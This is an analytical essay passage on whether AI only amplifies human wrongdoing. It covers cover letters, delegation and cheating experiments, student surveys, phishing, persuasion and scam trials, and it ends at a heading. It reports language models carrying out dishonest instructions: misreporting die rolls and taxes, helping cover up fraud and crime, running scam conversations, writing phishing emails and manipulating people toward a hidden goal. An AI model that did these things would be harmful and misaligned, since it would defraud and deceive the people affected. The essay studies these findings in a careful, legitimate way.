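Equalizing the time applicants need to write does more lasting damage than reducing it. If AI had made both applicants ten times faster, the stronger applicant would need 6 minutes and the weaker one 24. Everyone would write at first, but the employer could ask for ten times as much writing and restore the old gap of one hour against four. When both need 6 minutes, no number of letters separates the two groups, because ten letters take an hour and everybody sends them, while forty take four hours and nobody does.

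Cover letters also showed how interested an applicant was in the job, as the economist Judd Kessler explains in a column for Knowledge at Wharton. This signal can work even if everyone writes equally fast. Suppose someone who badly wants a job would spend up to three hours on a letter, and someone who would merely accept it would spend up to one. If a letter takes two hours, only the first person writes one, but if it takes six minutes, both do. Kessler observes that a tailored letter then becomes a requirement instead of an advantage, and applicants keep writing them because anyone who stops looks worse than the rest. Economists have since measured a loss of this kind among freelancers.

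Some applicants benefit from the change. A first-rate electrician who writes slowly in a second language might also have needed four hours, and the old system excluded her for a reason unrelated to her skill. Applicants also save time. In the example, the 20 able applicants used to spend 20 hours in total, and all 100 applicants now spend 10. Any estimate of marginal harm has to subtract gains like these from what employers and able applicants lose.

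Still, AI-written application letters are as hard a case for the amplification thesis as the honest complaint letter. One such letter among a hundred would do little damage, and application letters stop being a useful signal only because everybody sends an AI-written one. An observer would not expect this failure from anything about any applicant's character.

### Writing time and reading time

Even if letters remained perfectly informative, somebody would still have to read them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan maintains a collection of evidence on this problem. One entry, reported in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, describes a Californian cybersecurity firm where AI cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

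If each email takes a minute to read, a salesperson who spent 15 minutes writing each one could once send 32 in an eight-hour day, which took up 32 minutes of other people's time. At 45 seconds of writing per email, the same salesperson can send 640, which take 10 hours and 40 minutes to read. Once a message takes less time to write than to read, one full-time sender can use up more than one reader's working day. When writing took at least as long as reading, an organisation with as many readers as writers could always keep up.

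Readers can use AI too, and for some checks this closes the gap between how fast text can be written and how fast it can be checked. Software can look up whether a court case exists faster than a chatbot can invent one. But if a customer's letter claims that a bank employee promised her a refund by telephone, even good software can't verify that from the letter. Somebody has to find the recording or ask the employee. The gap is therefore likely to last longest where the facts lie outside the text.

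Some readers refuse to read text that looks machine-written. Kitson reports in *The fight against AI workslop* (2026) that a post on X in August reading "AI;DR (AI; didn't read)" received more than 16,000 likes. Refusing is understandable when the sender of a report hasn't read it either. But readers who refuse everything that looks machine-written will also ignore an honest complaint from someone who needed help with the wording.

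### The frictions organisations relied on

Narayanan argues more broadly that all kinds of organisations, not only public services, relied on friction. The collection lists 50 kinds of communication, from insurance claims and patent applications to dating-app messages, poems for literary competitions and tips from whistleblowers. A poetry competition open to anyone may never have needed to limit entries, because few people will write a poem just to enter. The organisers could easily overlook their reliance on this until the entries multiplied.

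Governments often knew about this friction, and according to Freedman, many official procedures are difficult on purpose. This matters when deciding whether the loss of friction is a harm, because when officials made an appeals process difficult, some people with good appeals gave up and had to live with the wrong decision.

The compilation grades its evidence with stars. Three stars mark a lead exhibit, which comes from a named institution and has a number that can be checked against a primary or nearly primary source. Two stars mark solid evidence that the pattern is not a one-off, and one star marks background that is real but thin, old, second-hand or from an interested party. A warning sign marks claims that are unverified, contested or from someone with something to sell. The email firm's 45-second figure gets two stars. A blog post with dramatic figures on the cost of cold emails gets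 one star and a warning, and the compilation advises against repeating the post's prediction that such pitches will be practically extinct by 2027.

This is more candid than most lists of alarming examples, but a high grade doesn't always mean that an item proves the point. The lead item on cold email is a finding that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. That share would have risen even if spammers had switched to AI and sent no more messages than before. Items are also ranked within each category by importance and persuasiveness, not only reliability. And because the collection gathers evidence that easily produced messages threaten to overwhelm their recipients, it is a poor guide to how often recipients coped.

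The title of Narayanan's companion essay, *Defending institutions against AI slop*, emphasizes protecting recipients over improving senders' character. In hiring, one such defence is to look for signals that still take effort. Kessler suggests recommendations, in-person interviews and an hour over coffee with a current employee, since that hour can't go to anyone else. There is some evidence that recommendations work. When Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young workers a letter from their summer-job supervisor, the workers' employment rose by 4.5% over the next year. The economists whose work Stafford discusses propose short trial contracts, so that employers can judge the work itself. Each of these defences also harms some people, such as applicants who have no former boss to ask or can't afford the train fare to an interview.

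### Earlier collapses in cost

Printing, typewriters, word processors and email all made text easier to produce, and societies adapted. Kauffmann (2026), in *The "AI Slop" Panic Is Nothing New*, compares complaints about AI with the alarm that he says professional writers raised about the typewriter in 1868. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the objection more carefully. It accepts that looking credible has suddenly become much easier before, and argues that people tended to respond by inventing new institutions to decide what deserved attention.

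Email, for example, made sending a message to a million people almost free, and spam followed. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making each sender's computer solve a small puzzle before sending a message, which would have slowed down bulk mailing. Email providers mostly relied on filters instead, and people kept using email.

But these earlier tools mainly made words easier to copy and send, and somebody still had to compose them. A council that receives 5,000 copies of a campaign postcard can read one and count the rest, and a spam filter can block a message it has already received a thousand times. Generative AI makes composing easier too, so the council can now receive 5,000 differently worded letters, each about the writer's own street. Software can group them by opinion, but if each letter reports a different pothole, somebody has to check every report.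 Tailoring also made cover letters informative, because neither the typewriter nor the word processor could do it for the applicant.

Most of the rest is an increase in what people already did. They padded essays, flattered employers and forwarded things they hadn't read long before 2022, and readers have complained of too many books since the first century of printing. Where AI only adds more of such material, the amplification thesis describes the harm well enough. The thesis fits less well when a sincere, well-written and individually tailored letter does harm only because everyone can now send one.

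Societies absorbed earlier tools, but that does not make the adjustment harmless. The first scientific journals appeared about two centuries after Gutenberg's press, and damage done before an institution adapts is still marginal harm. There may be less time to adapt now. Freedman reports that 63% of the British population had used a chatbot by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas 9% of households had internet access five years after the public launch of the World Wide Web. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because trying a chatbot once is easier than connecting a house, and most people already owned the phone they needed. But that ease is also why chatbots spread so quickly, while an examination system or a court's rules of procedure can take years to change.

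## Experiments and surveys: do people cheat more when a machine does the work?

If AI only amplifies what people already are, someone who is honest when acting alone should stay honest when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments on delegation, which means having another person or a machine do a task on one's behalf (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

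### The die-roll task

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* responds to the concern that the task looks artificial by citing decades of work that link behaviour in it to fare-dodging, skipping work and deceptive selling.

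In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple computer program do it. The second group wrote the program a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the roll was a 3. The third chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The fourth set a dial with seven notches, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

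Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but those offered a program could refuse it and report the rolls themselves. About half delegated. The results were almost the same in both studies.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest | Share if everyone had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in each roll | Ten true reports | about 95% | almost 0% |
| Wrote explicit rules | Six truthful rules | about 75% | almost 0% |
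| Chose training examples | The honest set | about 50% | 33% |
| Set the goal dial | The "maximize accuracy" end | about 15% | 14% |

About 5 out of every 100 people cheated when they typed in the rolls, compared with about 85 out of every 100 when they set the dial. Study 1 assigned people to the dial at random, so roughly 80 of those 85 would have reported honestly if they had typed in the rolls.

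The dial did make people cheat more, but 85% probably overstates how many meant to. The last column of the table, which is simple arithmetic and not part of the study, shows that a careless participant who clicked at random had only a one in seven chance of counting as honest. Moving the dial a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. Carelessness can't explain all of the cheating, though, because random clicking would have put 14% of people at the "maximize profit" end, and the institute's figures imply that at least 28% chose it.

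Study 2 also suggests that dishonest people didn't seek out the machine, though many people cheated once they were using it. Those who chose to delegate were no less honest than the people in Study 1, who had no choice about delegating. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when offered the dial or the training examples than when offered the rules, but about half delegated in each case.

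### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues propose plausible deniability as the explanation. Most people want the extra money but also want to see themselves, and be seen, as honest. Setting a dial to "maximize profit" lets them ask only for profit and leave the lying to the program, whereas writing a rule that turns threes into sixes makes them spell out the lie. Written instructions can also leave the lie unstated. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that in a later experiment with such instructions, one participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

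Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because the people who wrote rules had none and were still 20 percentage points less honest than those who typed in the rolls, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps it is easier to write one set of dishonest rules in advance than to lie about each roll, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. Participants' reports of how guilty and responsible they felt showed no clear pattern.

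Delegating to a machine may not protect a person's reputation. In a game where one person decides how to split a sum of money, people judged an unfair split even less acceptable if a language model had made it on someone's behalf, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026). Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people deal with machines, cites work in which handing decisions to artificial agents encouraged people to act for the good of the group.

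### What the dial changed

A defender of the amplification thesis can correctly point out that the participants already wanted the money. But random assignment made the four groups in Study 1 about equally greedy and scrupulous on average, so the differences in their conduct came from how they gave their instructions.

The dial also saved them almost no effort. Typing a 6 is as easy as typing a 3, so the people who reported the rolls themselves could have cheated without any extra time, skill or money, yet about 95% of them didn't. They count as unwilling even if "willing" includes everyone who would cheat when it took no effort. Anyone who attributes the dial users' cheating to a latent tendency would have to say that they were always willing to cheat as long as they didn't have to say so explicitly. That may be true of most people, but it would also mean that a designer can change how many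 of them cheat by choosing what they have to say explicitly.

These results count against the strict reading of the thesis, which holds that the tool doesn't change how many people are willing to do harm. People who use the tool to cheat are still to blame, since someone who sets a dial to profit knows roughly what will follow. The results are weaker evidence about *generative* AI than they first appear, because the programs people controlled with rules, training examples or a dial were simple algorithms that generated no text.

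### Human and machine accomplices

In Study 3, the first to include language models, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for reporting the ten rolls, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the people who wrote explicit rules. The study detected no difference between how much cheating people asked of the chatbot and how much they asked of the human.

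This result is much less alarming than the dial's, and it concerns the kind of interface most people now use. Someone typing to a chatbot can be as vague as the dial allows, but most participants simply said what they wanted. An agent is closer to the dial when it takes a broad goal, such as getting the largest possible refund, and works out the steps itself.

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people, without telling them whether the writer had meant them for a person or a machine. These human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who told the truth when the writer wanted ten sixes earned 10 cents instead of 50. Many still told the truth, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 usually misreported the rolls when given the same instructions.

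Another study replaced the die roll with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Cheating therefore hurt somebody, which it hardly does in the die-roll task. The researchers analysed instructions from 695 people, who on average wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. On $1,000 of income, the machine would declare $21 less, and the Red Cross would receive $7.35 less. The gap is small, but Köbis and colleagues note that two percentage points would matter a great deal to a tax authority.

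Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25–40 of every 100 fully dishonest instructions, and four language models carried out about 60–95. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the exact figures for GPT-4.

| Carried out in full, of 100 fully dishonest instructions | By people | By GPT-4 | Difference |
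|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll task | 42 | 93 | 51 |
| Tax task | 26 | 61 | 35 |

In the tax task, the same 100 requests produced more than twice as many complete frauds when they went to GPT-4 as when they went to people. GPT-4 refused as often as people did, with both declaring the full income for 35 of the requests. But people often compromised by declaring part of the income (39 requests), which GPT-4 almost never did (4 requests).

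For the instructor, this is amplification, because the instructor asked for a fraud and got one. But a thesis about people also has to account for the accomplice, and this one doesn't. A manager who wanted false accounts has always needed a bookkeeper willing to write them, and fraud was kept down because some bookkeepers refused. Using a model removes that check, even though the manager is no more dishonest than before.

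This comparison applies only when cheating would otherwise have required help from another person, who might have been reluctant. For people who fill in their own tax returns, the right baseline is what they would have declared alone.

The researchers add that harm could grow even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they ask of other people, because they will delegate more often once it is cheap and quick. That forecast is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure it. After trying all three methods, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves next time than delegate it, including most of those who had cheated.

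### Guardrails that work one task at a time

Without any added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The researchers tried three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a reminder that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest, and a flat ban, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user arrives, or at the end of the user's message.

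Of the six combinations, only the flat ban at the end of the user's message stopped the three newer models from cheating most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly reported honestly under all six. Köbis and colleagues don't know why it differed, but suggest that developers may have trained the newer models harder to please their users.

Results were better in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. Any of the three warnings at the end of the user's message made most models mainly honest, although the warnings still had less effect on Llama 3.3. The task-specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

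The most effective guardrail, a ban on a specific kind of cheating, is also the hardest to use widely. A general reminder could cover every task, but a ban on misreporting die rolls doesn't cover false mileage claims or fake product reviews. Someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate ban. Users who want to cheat also won't add the ban themselves. A company could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but only for the tasks it had thought of.

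### Small stakes and old models

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the rolls. Low stakes could push the result either way, since some people won't bother to lie for so little and others will think such a small lie doesn't matter. The participants were Americans recruited through an online platform. They also knew that the computer had shown them the rolls, so the researchers could check their reports. People tend to be more honest in this task when their reports can be checked. If participants had rolled a real die in private, fewer than 95% might have told the truth when typing the reports themselves, and the gap between typing and delegating might have been smaller. In the tax study, the researchers excluded 257 of 993 recruits who gave instructions that made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task.

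The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models, some of them newer, in a much more serious scenario. It instructed the models to protect a company's profits and tested whether they would help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven of those did so every time. The other four resisted, including GPT 5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

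Another of the four was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with nearly every request to lie about die rolls. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but the contrast suggests that a model can refuse to hide a violent crime and still help with petty cheating. Most everyday cheating is petty, so good results on tests of serious crime may not carry over to it. The findings about people will probably stay valid longer than the findings about models, because a new model doesn't change how people feel about spelling out a lie.

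### What students say they do

Researchers were already surveying students about cheating before ChatGPT existed, so schools offer a test outside the laboratory. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Victor Lee and colleagues at Stanford, compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found that cheating had stayed about the same. Lee and Denise Pope told Spector (2023), in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, that between 60% and 70% of students admitted to some form of cheating, and that the share had if anything fallen slightly. Lee later wrote in Vox that several studies from the 2010s had put the figure for high-school students above 80%.

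Later surveys found similar results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and concluded that AI had not altered the patterns of cheating. The latest figures come from *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), for which Challenge Success, a Stanford-affiliated charity, surveyed 6,499 students in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating had held steady since early 2024, but students reported working together less on assignments they were supposed to do alone, copying homework slightly less and using AI without permission slightly more.

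Taken at face value, this is good evidence for the amplification thesis, because students who would have copied from a friend now copy from a chatbot, which adds little harm. The charity worries about a different loss. Students learn by explaining the chemistry to a friend, and they miss that chance when the friend asks a chatbot instead.

The share of students who cheat can stay the same, however, even if those students cheat much more often. Suppose that 65 students in 100 used to cheat on two assignments a month each and now cheat on six (the numbers are invented). The share who cheat is still 65%, but the number of dishonest assignments has risen from 130 to 390 a month. When most students already cheat sometimes, the share also has little room to rise. Challenge Success partly avoids this problem by asking how often students engage in each behavior, but it added its question about AI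 only in early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so it has no earlier baseline.

### Why students' answers may mislead

Students may also lie about cheating, even in an anonymous survey. The trend will still be right as long as they hide the same share of their cheating every year, but AI might change the share that goes unreported. Pope told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that schools never treated help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and that students wonder why ChatGPT should be different. A student who thinks of the chatbot as a tutor will truthfully report no cheating, even if the teacher would call it cheating.

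*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates that compared what students said about their AI use with what they did. More than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. The sample is small, but a denial rate that high could easily hide the kind of change that the surveys did not find.

Other ways of asking give very different numbers. In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities, using an indirect method meant to make it easier to answer honestly. Chirikov told Maya L. Kapoor of UC Berkeley that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, and that the survey already feels as if it came from "a past life". Rismanchian and colleagues report that two other surveys that tried to reduce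 the shame of admitting to cheating found rates of 20% and 34% among college students.

Teenagers are more willing to report cheating by their classmates than their own. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’* (Small, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which nearly 60% said that students at their school cheat with chatbots very or somewhat often. Asking about classmates spares teenagers the shame of confessing, but their answers include rumour, and a hundred of them can all report the same well-known cheat. The surveys may also be out of date. The share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026), although much of that use is legitimate.

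### What students' work shows

Records of students' work don't depend on what they admit. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics course, from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. If students had just become quicker or lazier, their work on both kinds of problem should have changed.

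In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. There was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who do less of their work unsupervised.

Practising with a chatbot isn't necessarily cheating, so better evidence comes from a related test that universities use to place new students in mathematics courses. When nobody was watching, the time students took over word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but it didn't fall under supervision. Among a small set of problems that the software had assigned at random, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 74% would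 do so without supervision and 53% with it.

The size of the fall under supervision is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS. But it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use for students doing better on exactly the questions a chatbot can answer, and only when unsupervised.

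University grades have moved in a similar direction. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) reports another study by Chirikov, which found that the share of A grades at a large research university in Texas rose 13 percentage points from its 2022 level in courses with many tasks that AI can do. The rise was greatest where students did written work at home. Grades don't show whether students cheated or used AI in permitted ways, so they are weaker evidence than the supervised tests.

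The ALEKS records make it hard to believe the surveys suggesting that nothing changed after 2022. But the records average over students, so they don't show whether a few students began pasting in every problem or many began pasting in a few. Chirikov's survey can't show who changed either. It found that 26% of students who used AI daily had cheated with it, compared with 7% of those who used it monthly. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more, and Chirikov says the data can't distinguish between the two. Researchers would have to follow the same students over time to see whether those who used to do their own work stopped.

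## Experiments: what AI adds for someone who already means to deceive

People who already mean to deceive could benefit from AI in three ways. Better messages would fool a larger share of the people who read them. Cheaper messages would let the same fraudster try more people. AI could also make deception possible for people who can't write good English or keep up a convincing conversation. Researchers have mostly measured the quality of the messages and often their cost, but hardly anyone has directly tested whether AI lets people without these skills deceive others.

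### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending a fake message to get someone to click a harmful link or hand over a password. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive what they thought was targeted marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Of the people sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent an email by human experts. The rate was also 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote for each person, and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct.

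The tie between AI and the experts is less certain than it looks. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. For unknown reasons, 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13 (38%). The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails. With about 25 people in each group, the trial can't establish which was better.

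A much larger trial suggests that a skilled person still writes better phishing emails than a modest AI system. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university.

| Type of email | People sent it | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
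| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Having AI write the generic email didn't increase clicks, although the two generic emails were about different subjects. The increase came from tailoring each message to what the software found about the recipient online. That increase is smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers could tailor emails only to people with public information, and those people tended to click more on generic emails too. In six comparison groups of such people, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email, an average of about 6%. The click rate for AI-tailored emails was just under twice that average.

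The difference in cost is far larger. A tailored AI email cost about 3 cents, and a tailored human one took seven minutes. Per click, that is roughly 30 cents for the AI and 29 minutes of skilled work for the human. In the smaller trial, Heiding and colleagues reported about 4 cents by AI and 34 minutes by hand.

The quality gap has probably narrowed since these studies. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that run on a single graphics card, and Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024. The earlier *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69–79% for emails written by hand using an expert set of rules.

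*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test, run with Reuters journalists, of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers received 268 emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one, so about 4.5% of the emails got a click. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show what AI added. Figures in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), from before ChatGPT existed, imply that employees clicked on about 5.7% of simulated phishing emails. The two groups are too different for a proper comparison, but the 11% figure is not evidence that AI makes phishing more effective.

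None of these trials tested what novices could do with AI. Researchers who study phishing built the tools, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of giving more people access to AI.

### Political persuasion

Early evidence on propaganda also showed that AI reduced its cost more than it improved its quality. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The AI articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and matched or beat them once a person had edited the instructions and picked the best results. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that a Russian-backed propaganda site has since used AI to publish more without becoming less persuasive.

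A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections, which an article can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. A 51% gain would raise a 10-point shift in opinion to about 15 points. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the person mattered less.

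These methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods also made the information less accurate. This doesn't hurt a propagandist, but an honest campaigner who asks for the most persuasive chatbot available may get one that makes more false claims, even though they wanted none. This resembles the experiment in which people set a dial to profit and left the lying to the program, except that the campaigner may not know that more persuasion will mean more falsehood. The loss of accuracy therefore supports the new-harm thesis, even though the trial was about deliberate persuasion.

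AI's arguments are now more persuasive than most people's, and cheaper. Early systems were no more persuasive than people on average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. This is also the best evidence on access to persuasion in politics, because whoever runs the chatbot doesn't have to be persuasive, and no campaign could have hired a champion debater for every voter.

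*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by topic and country. Because the comparison was with cards, the trial doesn't show whether a human with the same hidden goal would have done as well. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded, so counting them is a poor measure of the danger.

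### Scams held in conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendship stage with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%).

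The difference is large, but the comparison favored the AI. The two partners recommended different apps. The human partners also had only six hours of training and no experience of scamming, so a professional scammer might have done much better than 18%.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to do the work. All 34 they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. It translated messages into languages including Arabic and Portuguese, so workers could deceive people whose language they didn't speak. This evidence comes from interviews rather than a trial, but it shows access more directly than any of the experiments do. Insiders also said that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for AI to run the conversations.

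Newer models may change that. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Of the 1,200 conversations, 61% ended in payment, and running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Eight of the models played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations.

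The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. The study also had no human seller for comparison. It does show that most current models will carry on a scammer's conversations for almost nothing. A fraudster who is bad at conversation could therefore leave it to a model, but would still have to set up the accounts and collect the money, steps the study didn't cover.

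### Why cheap messages reach new victims

Squire gave the simulated buyers different temperaments. The most guarded buyers, who wanted some proof of the seller's identity, paid in 21% of the conversations that went ahead, compared with 87–92% for the others. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds drop targets who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. If that work costs much less, scammers have less reason to drop anyone.

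A worked example shows how this can happen even if AI's messages are no better than a person's. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a successful phishing attack brings in $136. They had no good figure for the share of clicks that lead to a loss, so they used 2.35%, a typical conversion rate in lawful marketing. If 54% of recipients click, 10,000 emails produce about 127 victims.

In their model, writing an email by hand takes half an hour. At $2.25 an hour, their figure for the average wage worldwide, 10,000 emails cost about $11,350 to write and send. With AI, each email takes a minute of human time and a few cents of computing, so 10,000 cost about $875. The first row of the table uses their estimates. The other two rows are hypothetical cases, one in which people have only $40 to lose and one in which they are a tenth as likely to be fooled.

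| Target | Victims per 10,000 emails | Loss per victim | Fraudster's profit by hand | Fraudster's profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 127 | $136 | $5,922 | $16,397 |
| Poorer | 127 | $40 | –$6,270 | $4,205 |
| More sceptical | 13 | $136 | –$9,582 | $893 |

A fraudster who writes by hand makes money only from the typical targets and loses money on the others. With AI, all three groups are profitable, even though each group's success rate is the same for both methods.

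The result depends on how long it takes to write an email by hand. If it takes only seven minutes, as in the German trial, 10,000 emails cost about $2,725, which makes poorer people worth attacking by hand, but still not sceptical people. The table also leaves out the cost of building the AI tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. A fraudster would have to send about 180,000 emails to sceptical people to earn that back, so AI mainly makes a difference to large operations and anyone who can get a ready-made tool.

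Low cost also lets a fraudster try the same person again. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 4% of the simulated emails led an employee to do something dangerous. But each of the 14,733 employees received up to eight emails, and a quarter of them did something dangerous at least once.

All of this is amplification, since AI makes nobody in the example dishonest. But AI can change who the victims are. Someone with $40 to lose used to be safe because deceiving them cost more than $40, and the fraudster's character doesn't explain why they have lost that protection. The loss may also be more serious than it appears in the table, since $40 can matter more to a poor person than $136 does to someone who is well off.

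### Volunteers and paid attention

One objection to these trials is that their participants had agreed to take part and were often paid for their attention. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the chatbot, and Gressel and colleagues asked for 15 minutes of chat a day with each partner. Outside a trial, voters and fraud targets can close the window or delete the message. For ethical reasons, the researchers also counted clicks and app installations instead of actual thefts. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is further still from real fraud, because it asked people what they would do with messages they knew were phishing. It acknowledges that their answers don't estimate how often real phishing would succeed.

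The objection is right about the size of the effects. Tailored AI emails got 54% of the volunteers to click, but only 10% of the German university's employees, who hadn't volunteered and couldn't opt out. AI's advantage also shrank, which wouldn't have happened if being a volunteer raised the click rate equally in every group. Its emails got four and a half times as many clicks as ordinary phishing among the volunteers, but less than twice as many among comparable employees.

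A better reply is that some features of the trials make people harder to fool. The university warned its employees that a phishing exercise was coming. Heiding and Lermen think their older volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study about emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the trial with 101 people, only 60 showed any sign of activity after signing up. Some of the rest may never have seen the email.

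Cheap attacks also don't need a high success rate to make money. If 10% of people click and the other figures for typical targets stay the same, 10,000 AI emails still bring in about $3,200 at a cost of $875. The objection therefore lowers the estimate of what AI adds to phishing, but attackers still have a reason to use it.

It is harder to answer for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. But they mostly choose a general-purpose chatbot, and a propagandist would have to get them to talk to a different one. Scammers also have to get strangers to talk to them. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their trial couldn't test the first few messages, when many real targets stop replying.

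## Records from hiring and science: what happens when good writing stops showing effort

Hiring and science are a better test than phishing and romance scams of whether AI does harm when nobody intends it. Scammers mean to deceive, while most job applicants and scientists only want work or a publication. Employers and journal editors have long treated careful writing as a sign of care in general. If the writing was a useful sign because it took effort, AI should improve what applicants and scientists write while readers learn less from it.

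### A button that writes the letter

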